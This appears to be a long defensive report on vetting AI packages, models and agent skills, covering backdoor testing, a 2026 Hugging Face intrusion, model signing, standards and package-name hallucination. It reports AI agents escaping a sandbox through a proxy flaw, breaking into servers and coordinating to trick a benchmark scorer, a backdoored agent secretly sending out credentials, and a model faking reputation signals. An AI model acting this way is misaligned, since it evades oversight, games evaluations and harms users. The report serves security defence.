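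The next step is to test the model on the buyer's own work. If 1,000 typical tasks produce no bad behaviour, the buyer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on similar tasks is below 0.3%. This result doesn't cover unusual inputs that an attacker might choose, so some tests should vary the likely triggers, such as the date, the company's name and the names of its competitors.

*SilentCall* (2026) trained an agent that behaved correctly until the computer's clock reached a chosen year. From then on, the agent sent the user's credentials to an attacker while carrying out the requested task, and its reply mentioned only the task. Setting the clock several years ahead on an isolated test machine takes little effort and might expose a backdoor like this before the model goes into use.

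The theft would appear in a log of the agent's tool calls but not in its replies. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), *SilentCall* detected its own backdoor by monitoring those calls, by sampling unusually random answers, and by examining the weights.

Limited permissions reduce the damage a hidden behaviour can do, even if nobody finds its trigger. An agent that summarises contracts doesn't need cloud keys, and a firewall can restrict it to the few network addresses it uses. Limiting who can send the model text also helps. An outsider can't easily get a secret phrase to a model that reads only a company's internal files, though ordinary use could still set off a trigger based on a date or topic.

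Restricting a model's permissions does little to prevent harm from its output, such as a security flaw in generated code. A company that uses a downloaded model to write software should review and test that code before running it anywhere important.

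## The Hugging Face breach, reused account names and signed models

The usual way to avoid an impostor is to download a model from its developer's own Hugging Face account. Users must still trust the site to protect the stored files from intruders and to stop strangers from taking over the account name. In September 2025 researchers showed that anyone could take over an abandoned account name, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into the site. A signature from the developer lets users check a model's files without relying on the site.

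### The July 2026 breach

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on a server that automatically processes uploaded datasets. They then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found that they had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (web applications hosted on the site). It did not yet know which AI model the agents were using.

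Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been measuring its models' hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. The test machines had no direct internet access and could install packages only through an internal proxy. Companies often use such proxies to control what their machines download, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in this one and reached the internet through it.

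OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, played a smaller part, and no human directed the attack.

Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

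The agents came closest to a supply chain attack on 13 July. They used a stolen key to change a private Hugging Face source repository and open a draft proposal to merge the change. This started the repository's automated workflow, which ran some of their code, but nobody merged the change and it never reached a release.

### Did the agents alter any published models?

There is fairly good evidence that the agents did not alter any models. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from a machine they had used and compared them with its own. In its first statement, it said its software packages and container images were "verified clean", but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the models. By 27 July it said the five datasets were the only customer content the agents had accessed. OpenAI had its own records of the agents' work, and its account of the intrusion describes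 stolen data and credentials but no altered models.

The agents did write to public parts of the site. They used one public dataset to send commands to the hijacked servers and collect the results. They also "repurposed" a public dataset repository to store a private file in encrypted pieces. This fits Hugging Face's statement if the agents had created that repository themselves, but the statement is slightly too broad if it belonged to a user. Nobody has reported that the files harmed anyone who downloaded them.

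The agents' goal also helps to explain why they left models alone. Hugging Face and OpenAI first thought the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through an improvised message board.

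The second explanation is more convincing because the investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI agrees that most of the agents already had the right answer. The effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

On either explanation, the agents had no reason to put malware in a popular model, so the fact that they left models alone is little reassurance about what a criminal with the same access might do. It isn't clear whether that access would have been enough to change stored model files, but an attacker might not have needed it. On 10 July, before the break-in, one agent found 14 working user credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset, all for accounts that could write to the site. Anyone who found them could have tried to replace those users' models without attacking Hugging Face.

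### How the two companies noticed

The language models that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. The agents first ran commands on the company's servers on Saturday 11 July, and the last action it recovered was on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

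Commercial AI models then blocked requests to help with the investigation because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead analysed the logs with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July. Its first announcement credited its security team with discovering the activity, but the alert behind this discovery came six days after the intrusion had ended.

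### Account names that anyone could register again

A trusted name can also point to an attacker's model without any break-in. Programs usually request a Hugging Face model by its account and model name, such as `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, an invented example from Unit 42. In September 2025 Unit 42 reported that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name. An attacker could then create a model with the old model name, and programs that still requested it could download the attacker's version.

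The danger is harder to notice if the developer has moved the model to another account. Suppose a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, transfers its models, including `toothfAIry`, and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If an attacker then registers `DentalAI` and uploads a model called `toothfAIry`, the redirect stops and the programs receive the attacker's model without interruption. If a developer deletes an account without moving the model, programs that request it fail until somebody registers the name again, although the model's return could look like the end of an outage.

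Cloud companies passed this risk on to their customers. The catalogues in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry include Hugging Face models, and both still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Unit 42 registered one deleted account's name from each catalogue and uploaded models that opened a reverse shell. Deploying the models gave it access to the machines running them. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, Unit 42 had the permissions of the deployed model's environment, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's account. Google's data science site Kaggle also listed vulnerable models.

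A customer could have chosen one of these models without visiting Hugging Face. Vertex AI showed a green tick beside models Google had verified, but the tick meant only that the model could run on the service.

Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could register. It did not publish an exact number, and some of the references were in documentation or example notebooks that may rarely run. All the attacks it described were its own demonstrations, which showed that the method worked but did not establish whether criminals had used it.

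After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue every day for models with deleted authors and blocking their deployment, as SC Media also reports. This removes most of the risk on Vertex AI, but an attacker might register a deleted name before the next scan, and the author would then no longer appear to be missing. The scan also doesn't protect programs that download directly from Hugging Face. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem, but warned in its report that anyone who requested models by name alone was still at risk.

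A marketplace could solve most of this problem by never reissuing the name of an account that had published a widely used model. This would inconvenience few newcomers, since few need one particular name. Users can search their own code for references to models whose authors have disappeared, including in default settings and comments, which people may overlook. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends checking a model once, then keeping a copy in the organisation's own storage.

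### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models of any size or format. A model usually consists of several files, so the signature has to cover all of them:

1. The signing tool calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It makes a list of the files' paths and hashes, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
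3. The developer signs the whole list once.
4. The tool saves the list and signature in a separate file, which the developer can publish with the model.

To verify the model, a user runs the same tool on the downloaded folder. The tool checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. If somebody changed one line of the chat template, the hashes no longer match, even if the weights are the same. This makes signing useful against the poisoned templates that Hugging Face's scanners missed.

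The user also has to know who should have signed the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the tool, shows that the verification command requires the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirmed it. An attacker can produce a valid signature under their own identity, so the user should get the expected one from somewhere the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the developer's website. Anyone who takes over the developer's Hugging Face account can change the identity listed on the model's page.

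Developers can sign models with Sigstore, an ordinary key, a certificate or a hardware device, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool's own description.

Adoption is hard to measure. HiddenLayer, which helped to develop the tool, names NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Kaggle as marketplaces adopting the standard, but this does not show how many of their models are signed or how many users check the signatures. Nobody seems to have published how many of the most popular models on Hugging Face are signed. A rough count would be simple, because the signature is a separate file that developers would normally keep beside the model.

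Even if every major developer signed its models, many people would still run unsigned ones. Converting a model to a smaller GGUF version changes the weights file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. A volunteer who makes the conversion could sign it, but that signature would only identify the volunteer.

### What pins, hashes and signatures cover

A pinned revision, a hash and a developer's signature protect against different failures. The table applies when the user has pinned the full identifier of a known-good version, got the hash from outside the marketplace, and knows which identity should have signed.

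| What goes wrong | Pinned revision | Separate hash | Developer's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger registers the developer's old account name | Loading fails or returns the original files | Rejects a different file | Rejects the stranger's model |
| An intruder makes the marketplace send altered files | May not notice | Rejects them | Rejects them |
| A thief uploads a new version with the developer's marketplace token | Keeps the old version | Rejects the new one | Rejects it unless the thief can also sign |
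| A thief can upload and sign as the developer | Keeps the old version | Rejects the new one | Accepts the new one |
| The developer's original release is harmful | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Pinning a model to a revision protects against reused account names because Hugging Face derives each revision's identifier from the contents of the repository. An attacker could upload an exact copy of the old model, but can't give a different model the same identifier. The pin must be the full identifier, not a branch name such as `main`, because the new owner of an account could recreate the branch.

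However, a normal download doesn't recalculate that identifier from the files it receives, so users have to trust Hugging Face to send the right ones. A pin would therefore be weaker than a separate hash if intruders controlled the site's servers. After the July breach, anyone who had recorded hashes beforehand could check their models without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

Signatures are more convenient than pins and hashes when a developer fixes a fault. The fixed version has new hashes, so users who rely on pins and hashes have to decide whether to accept it and then update their records. Users who rely on signatures can accept it at once if the same developer signed it. But if a thief can sign as the developer, these users may accept the thief's version just as readily, so signatures then offer less protection than pins and hashes.

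### If a thief takes over the developer's account

A stolen Hugging Face token, like the 14 that the agents found, is enough to upload a new version, but the token alone is not enough to sign it if the developer signs with a hardware device or another account. If an automated workflow on GitHub signs each release, a thief who controls the developer's GitHub account could produce a valid signature. This happened in the second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, when the project's own pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0.

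A thief who can't sign a model could also delete its signature file. As long as unsigned models are common, a missing signature probably wouldn't make most users suspicious. Anyone who relies on signatures should record which developers sign their models and refuse unsigned versions from them.

A model is hardest to check the first time people download it, because they have no earlier version to compare it with. They can ask a colleague for the hash of an older copy, or look for one on another site where the developer publishes. Choosing an older revision from the model's history may also help, but its date doesn't prove its age, because Git, which records the history, lets whoever makes a change set the date.

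## What standards and laws require of those who use third-party AI parts

Most published criteria for choosing third-party AI parts are voluntary, including those from OWASP (a non-profit organisation for software security), NIST, the European standards body ETSI and several national security agencies. Two European Union laws are binding, but they mainly impose duties on companies that sell software or provide high-risk AI systems, and they do little to stop a developer from installing a badly chosen package for internal use.

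### OWASP and NIST

OWASP is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, and it now publishes similar lists for AI. On 3 August, it released the latest list for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). Supply chain risks rank fourth, one place lower than in 2025, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The 2025 entry, OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, makes ten recommendations. Six of them help most in choosing a part:

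- Vet suppliers, including their terms and privacy policies, and review their security regularly.
- Scan for known vulnerabilities and fix them, including in development environments that hold sensitive data.
- Test a third-party model by attacking it in the uses planned for it.
- Keep a signed, up-to-date inventory of components.
- Use models only from verifiable sources, and check signatures and hashes.
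- Test supplied models and data for signs of tampering.

The other four cover licences, shared development environments, a patching policy and models that run on users' devices. OWASP recommends testing a model in its planned use because someone can train a model to do well on a published safety benchmark.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for AI agents. Its fourth entry, ASI04, covers tools, data sources and other parts that an agent loads while it runs. *OWASP ASI04*, a guide by the security vendor PointGuard AI, argues that a fixed inventory can't catch poisoning in parts loaded this way. According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained*, OWASP's main example is impersonation of MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools.

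OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) is the only document here devoted to skills. It addresses publishers, marketplaces and users, and its checks are much more specific:

- Reject unsigned skills, and link each publisher to a verified signing identity.
- Scan a skill when it is published and again at installation, including everything it depends on.
- Record the hash of each installed skill and raise an alert if the skill changes.
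- Pin nested dependencies by hash.
- Never run a "Prerequisites" section automatically without the user's explicit review.
- Run skills in a sandbox and log what they do.
- In a company, install only from an internal collection of approved skills.

This list is still a draft, version 0.5, and its contents are unsettled. The June document lists the fifth risk as unsafe loading of data, but OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, a page from the web version, lists it as untrusted external instructions. The sample code for verifying signatures also checks only one file, although a skill is a folder, so anyone who copied it unchanged could leave the skill's scripts unchecked.

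NIST's main guidance on the subject, Special Publication 800-218A, was published in July 2024 and is voluntary. It adds AI practices to NIST's general framework for secure software development, and it addresses organisations that produce models, build systems with them or buy those systems. Before using a third-party model or other AI part, they should verify its integrity, origin and security, scan it for malicious content and test it thoroughly. In December 2025 NIST released a draft revision of the general framework, but not of the AI publication.

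### The European standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is more demanding. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Anyone who claims to meet it must follow the provisions that use "shall", while those that use "should" are recommendations.

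The standard divides most duties between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy it. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own use is both. Its compulsory duties include these:

- Assess the AI-specific risks of any external component before using it.
- Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems.
- Keep an inventory of assets, including how they depend on one another.
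- Justify in writing the use of any poorly documented or poorly secured model or component, assess its risks, add protections, and share the documentation with users.
- Re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use.
- Test the system before deployment, and log system and user actions afterwards.

The requirement for a written justification is unusual and probably useful. ETSI's example of an acceptable reason is that no other supplier existed. A team that wants an "uncensored" model from an unknown volunteer might reconsider if it had to explain the choice to its users. However, ETSI does not define what counts as well documented, so a company could avoid the duty by judging a component's documentation generously.

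Other provisions are looser than they first appear. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they release, but no provision specifically directs users to compare those hashes with the files they download. Users only need some process to authenticate their assets. Analysing the logs is recommended but not required, so a company could meet the standard without reading them.

EN 304 223 is a voluntary standard. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so meeting the standard probably isn't enough on its own to show compliance with EU law. But a customer can make the standard binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract.

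### Joint guidance from security agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the broadest joint guidance on AI supply chains and updated it on 5 March 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom co-signed it, but CISA, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, did not. The guidance is for large organisations and governments that develop or deploy AI, and it leaves them to decide which measures to prioritise.

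The agencies tell buyers to require suppliers to list a system's parts and to prefer model formats that can't run code. Buyers should also check hashes or signatures, test a model at the start and periodically afterwards, and monitor its inputs and outputs. An organisation should keep a register of the exact model versions it has verified, tested and approved, much as a lock file records exact package versions, and repeat the process for every new version.

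The agencies warn in their guidance that a hash shows only that a file matches its source and can't rule out tampering before publication. They also warn that it can be hard to verify how well security tools work. Their suggestion that fine-tuning can help against poisoned models needs more caution, because fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor without removing it.

### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces official support for the idea to 2023, when CISA wrote that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on.

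On 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published agreed guidance on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should contain. CISA took part, but the NSA was not among the publishers. The guidance has 50 elements, of which ten describe the SBOM itself, nine the whole system, 13 each model and ten each dataset. The other eight cover infrastructure, security and performance. The guidance is not mandatory, and the French agency ANSSI expects its contents to change as AI develops, according to its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

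On 29 July, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and 15 partner organisations updated the general rules for SBOMs. The updated rules are also voluntary and apply to AI software, but add no fields for models or datasets. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type `machine-learning-model`, and its `modelCard` section holds details such as architecture, training data, test results and limitations. SPDX 3.0 has an `AIPackage` with fields such as `typeOfModel`, `informationAboutTraining`, `limitation` and `safetyRiskAssessment`, and a `trainedOn` link from a model to its datasets. Another SPDX field, `autonomyType`, records whether the system can act without a human. The G7 group considered including autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may treat it differently. The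 omission is unfortunate, because the harm a hijacked part can do depends heavily on what the system may do unsupervised.

The example below is a short CycloneDX entry for a volunteer's GGUF version of a Qwen model. The volunteer's account is invented. The first, second and last fields follow GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's draft for checking AI bills of materials.

| What it records | CycloneDX field | Entry |
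|---|---|---|
| Kind of part | `type` | `machine-learning-model` |
| Name | `name` | `Qwen3-8B-GGUF` |
| Who published this file | `publisher` | `example-volunteer` |
| Exact version | `purl` | the Hugging Face account, model name and full revision identifier |
| Fingerprint of the file | `hashes` | its SHA-256 hash |
| Original model | `pedigree.ancestors` | `Qwen/Qwen3-8B` |
| Licence | `licenses` | `Apache-2.0` |
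| Training | `modelCard.modelParameters` | training datasets unknown |

Entries like this save time when someone discovers a malicious part. After Malspark reported five GGUF models in November 2026, a company with such a list for every system could have searched the lists at once for the two account names, instead of asking each team what it had downloaded.

### How complete the lists are

There seem to be few good figures on how complete real AI bills of materials are. Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, give some indication, because a tool can fill in many fields only if the developer has provided the information. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang and colleagues found that developers of Hugging Face models most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and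 evaluation. They filled in the training section most consistently, though even that section may not name every dataset.

CISA's rules require whoever writes a component list to state whether a missing detail is unknown or deliberately withheld. The recipient may treat the list as incomplete if an essential detail is withheld. The list should also include transitive dependencies, so that a company can rule out a newly discovered problem if the affected component isn't listed.

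However, the rules let developers omit some files that can affect the security of AI parts. CISA lets authors leave files that aren't code off the list, although it allows them to include those relevant to security. A list could therefore follow the rules and omit a skill's `SKILL.md`, the file that contained the false prerequisites in most of the ClawHavoc skills. The hash field in the G7 guidance can cover the weights or other model files, so a developer could also record the hash of some safetensors weights and omit the separate chat template.

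A more basic objection is that a list of parts doesn't show that any part is safe. An accurate list would have included LiteLLM 1.107.0 under its real name, with the correct publisher and a matching hash. The G7 group accepts that a list is not enough alone and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This doesn't protect the first victims, because it helps only after somebody has found the problem.

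The list may also be wrong. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out that claims about a model's origin, training data or scan results are rarely tied cryptographically to the model's files, so a genuine scan report could accompany a file that was never scanned. They propose a gate that checks signed claims before a part enters a trusted environment. A signature on the list itself shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are correct.

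A bill of materials is still worth having for a company with many AI systems, mainly because it speeds up the response to an attack. A developer with one small application gets much of the same benefit from a lock file and a record of the model's revision and hash.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that sell products containing software in the EU. Article 13 requires these manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, so that the components don't compromise the product's security. The requirement also covers free, open-source components that nobody sells.

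The Act doesn't prescribe one set of checks. Its introductory notes suggest that, depending on the risk, a manufacturer might check that a component carries the EU's CE conformity mark, receives regular security updates and has no vulnerabilities listed in the European database, or test it further. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the maintainer and deal with the problem in its own product.

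Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most other duties, including due diligence on components, apply from 11 December 2027. Breaching the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Manufacturers must also include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but it needs to cover only top-level dependencies. If a product uses a package built on LiteLLM, the manufacturer could therefore leave LiteLLM out of the SBOM that EU law requires. CISA's voluntary rules are stricter about which dependencies an SBOM must cover.

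The Act treats open-source developers differently according to their role:

- Volunteers who publish free software without making money from it have no manufacturer's duties.
- Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use over the long term, such as foundations, have lighter duties and face no fines. The Act calls them stewards.
- Companies that sell open-source software count as manufacturers. This would probably include LiteLLM for its enterprise version.

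This division is reasonable because a volunteer who gives code away can't be expected to guarantee it for every company that uses it. But it leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer. The Act gives marketplaces few new duties, since hosting software on an open repository does not in itself count as putting it on the market. It also doesn't require due diligence from a company that runs a downloaded package only for its own staff.

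### The AI Act

The main rule on suppliers in the EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, is in Article 25. The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a component for it. The agreement sets out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This exemption covers the suppliers of many AI packages and skills. Providers must still describe in their technical documentation any third-party tools and pre-trained systems they used. Article 15 also requires appropriate measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components.

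Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. Developers of open models are exempt from this duty if they publish the weights and other key details, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models.

The Act as adopted applies its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 for most uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note from June, describes the Act's parallel obligations as binding "once in effect", which is consistent with either timetable. Providers should check the dates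 in the current consolidated text, because they determine whether written agreements with suppliers are already required.

### Where the documents agree and differ

| Document | Inventory | Known source | Integrity check | Testing | Monitoring | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language models (2025) | Signed SBOM | Verifiable sources only | Signatures and hashes | Attack tests in the planned use | Shared development environments | Not named |
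| OWASP, skills | All installed skills | Verified signing identity | Signatures and pinned hashes | Scans and a sandbox | Logs, and alerts when a skill changes | Main subject |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Records of components' origins | Verify origin | Verify before use | Scan and test before use | Inputs and outputs | Not named |
| ETSI | Required | Risk assessment and due diligence | Developers publish hashes | Re-run evaluations | Logs required, analysis recommended | Not named, but "external component" is broad |
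| Australian Cyber Security Centre | SBOM and AI bill of materials | Trusted, transparent sources | Hashes or signatures | At the start and periodically | Inputs and outputs | Not named |
| Cyber Resilience Act | At least top-level dependencies | Due diligence | No set method for components | Regular security tests of the product | Handling and reporting of vulnerabilities | Only in products sold |
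| AI Act, high-risk systems | Third-party tools in the documentation | Written agreements, with an open-source exemption | Measures against tampering | Before sale | Logs and monitoring after sale | Only in high-risk systems |

The documents agree on most of the basic steps but call for different kinds of proof. OWASP's lists and the Australian guidance name technical checks that an engineer can carry out, while ETSI and the two laws rely more on assessments and records. An auditor can more easily confirm that a risk assessment exists than judge its quality.

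Standards and guidance also tend to favour prompt updates. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends a patching policy, and the Australian guidance tells organisations to keep software up to date with security patches. Neither document mentions a cooldown, nor does the ETSI standard, so a company that adopts any of the three should add its own.

Standards and laws cover agent skills least well. The G7 guidance covers AI agents and "other software tools and components", but has no field for a skill's instructions. Under ETSI's standard, a skill could count as an external component, and perhaps as a change to the system's prompts, which developers should record in an audit log. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a skill written entirely in English counts as a component. The manufacturer would still have to consider it when assessing the whole product's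 risks. A buyer who wants a supplier to vet skills should therefore name skills, prompts and chat templates in the contract instead of relying on the word "component".

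## A vetting procedure tested against the cases

Most official documents list checks without defining a passing result. A team can give each check a pass condition, worded so that two people would reach the same answer. The table gives pass conditions for the five questions that the `agent-framework` attack raised, in the order a team would meet them.

| When | The part passes if | Packages | Models | Skills |
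|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | the developer's own site names this exact part and account, or the team has written down why it trusts somebody else | Look up every name an AI model suggested | Check who converted or modified the weights | Check the publisher and any package the skill installs |
| Before installing | somebody has checked the files that will run and recorded their version and hashes | Lock file, releases at least seven days old, no unexplained start-up files | Safetensors or GGUF, custom code off, developer's chat template, pinned revision | Every file read, no downloads from unfamiliar sources, copy saved |
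| At run time | it works with access only to what is on a written list | Own keys, spending limits, few outgoing connections | No keys, no uploads | Sandbox, with a log of commands |
| At each update | somebody can explain every change that lets it run or send something new | Compare with the last release | Compare the template and settings, repeat the tests | Compare with the saved copy |
| After an incident | every old key it could reach has stopped working | Rebuild the machine | Search for other copies of the file | Also undo changes to the agent's settings |

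One command can install dozens of packages, so software has to do most of the checking. PyPI recommends setting a cooldown for the whole machine, which also covers packages that an editor or agent installs by itself. It also warns that `pip freeze`, which lists installed packages, doesn't produce a lock file, because the list has no hashes. A model or skill usually comes from one account, and a person can check it by hand.

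### Package names that language models invent

Developers often get package names from language models, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for the next person who gets the same advice, a technique called slopsquatting.

The main study of the problem, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. It tested 16 models on programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. Some tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected 576,000 code samples and searched them for install commands. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the task needed, then compared the answers with lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

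Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. OpenAI's commercial models invented 5.2% of their package names, compared with 21.7% for the open models. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so most of the names came from the follow-up questions. A developer who never asks those questions would see fewer invented names.

An attacker needs names that come up repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

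Newer commercial models invent package names about as rarely as the best models of 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist, and DeepSeek's open model was no worse than the closed ones. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

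Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average. Letting the models look up relevant information first cut this to 11.5%. Churilov's models also worked without lookup, so a coding agent that searches PyPI before answering may invent fewer names.

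Few people seem to register the package names that models invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had become real packages within about six months. One contained malware, and there could be more, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. At least 23 other names the models suggested had belonged to malware that the marketplaces had already removed.

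There is good evidence that people and agents install packages whose names language models made up. *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article by Durnas for Aikido, describes a researcher who uploaded an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept inventing. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into its documentation. Another invented name, `react-codeshift`, first appeared in a batch of 47 agent skills written by a language model. It had spread to 237 repositories before an Aikido researcher registered it in January 2026.

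It is harder to show that a criminal chose a name because models invent it. Durnas's best candidate is `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package whose name resembles that of a genuine tool. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February. But Durnas acknowledges that an attacker could have picked the name to catch human mistakes.

A package name should pass only if it appears in the real project's own installation instructions. Checking that the package exists is not enough, because *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the wrong names its detector flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A cooldown would block a name registered yesterday, but not one that an attacker registered months ago and nobody reported.

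### An email connector that turned malicious

`postmark-mcp` was an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to Koi, its first 15 versions did only that. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. The emails still arrived, so users had no reason to suspect a problem.

The package would have failed the first check. Postmark had never published a connector on npm, and the package's developer had copied the code of Postmark's genuine connector from GitHub.

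People who had already installed the package had their last chance to notice the change when they updated it. Comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have shown a single new line with an unfamiliar email address, which takes a minute to read. Software that always fetches the newest version, like the editor plugin that installed LiteLLM in March, installs updates without this check.

The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. A seven-day cooldown would have been too short, because it would have ended on 24 September, one day before the report.

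ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September. If so, all 15 clean versions came out within about two days, although Koi presents the package as a tool that had earned its users' trust. The number of past versions is therefore a poor sign of a long record, and a buyer should look at the release dates.

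The damage is unknown. Koi estimated that the package was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but this was not based on a count of victims. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, treated each of those as a separate organisation, and assumed 10 to 50 emails a day for each.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove it from computers that had already installed it. After an incident, a team has to search its own machines because the marketplace page may be gone.

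### A model that faked support for its own code

People without time to read code often rely on reputation, such as a project's stars or the number of people who support a change. In July 2026, an AI model tried to exploit this habit during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The agents in the test had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off their safeguards against hacking.

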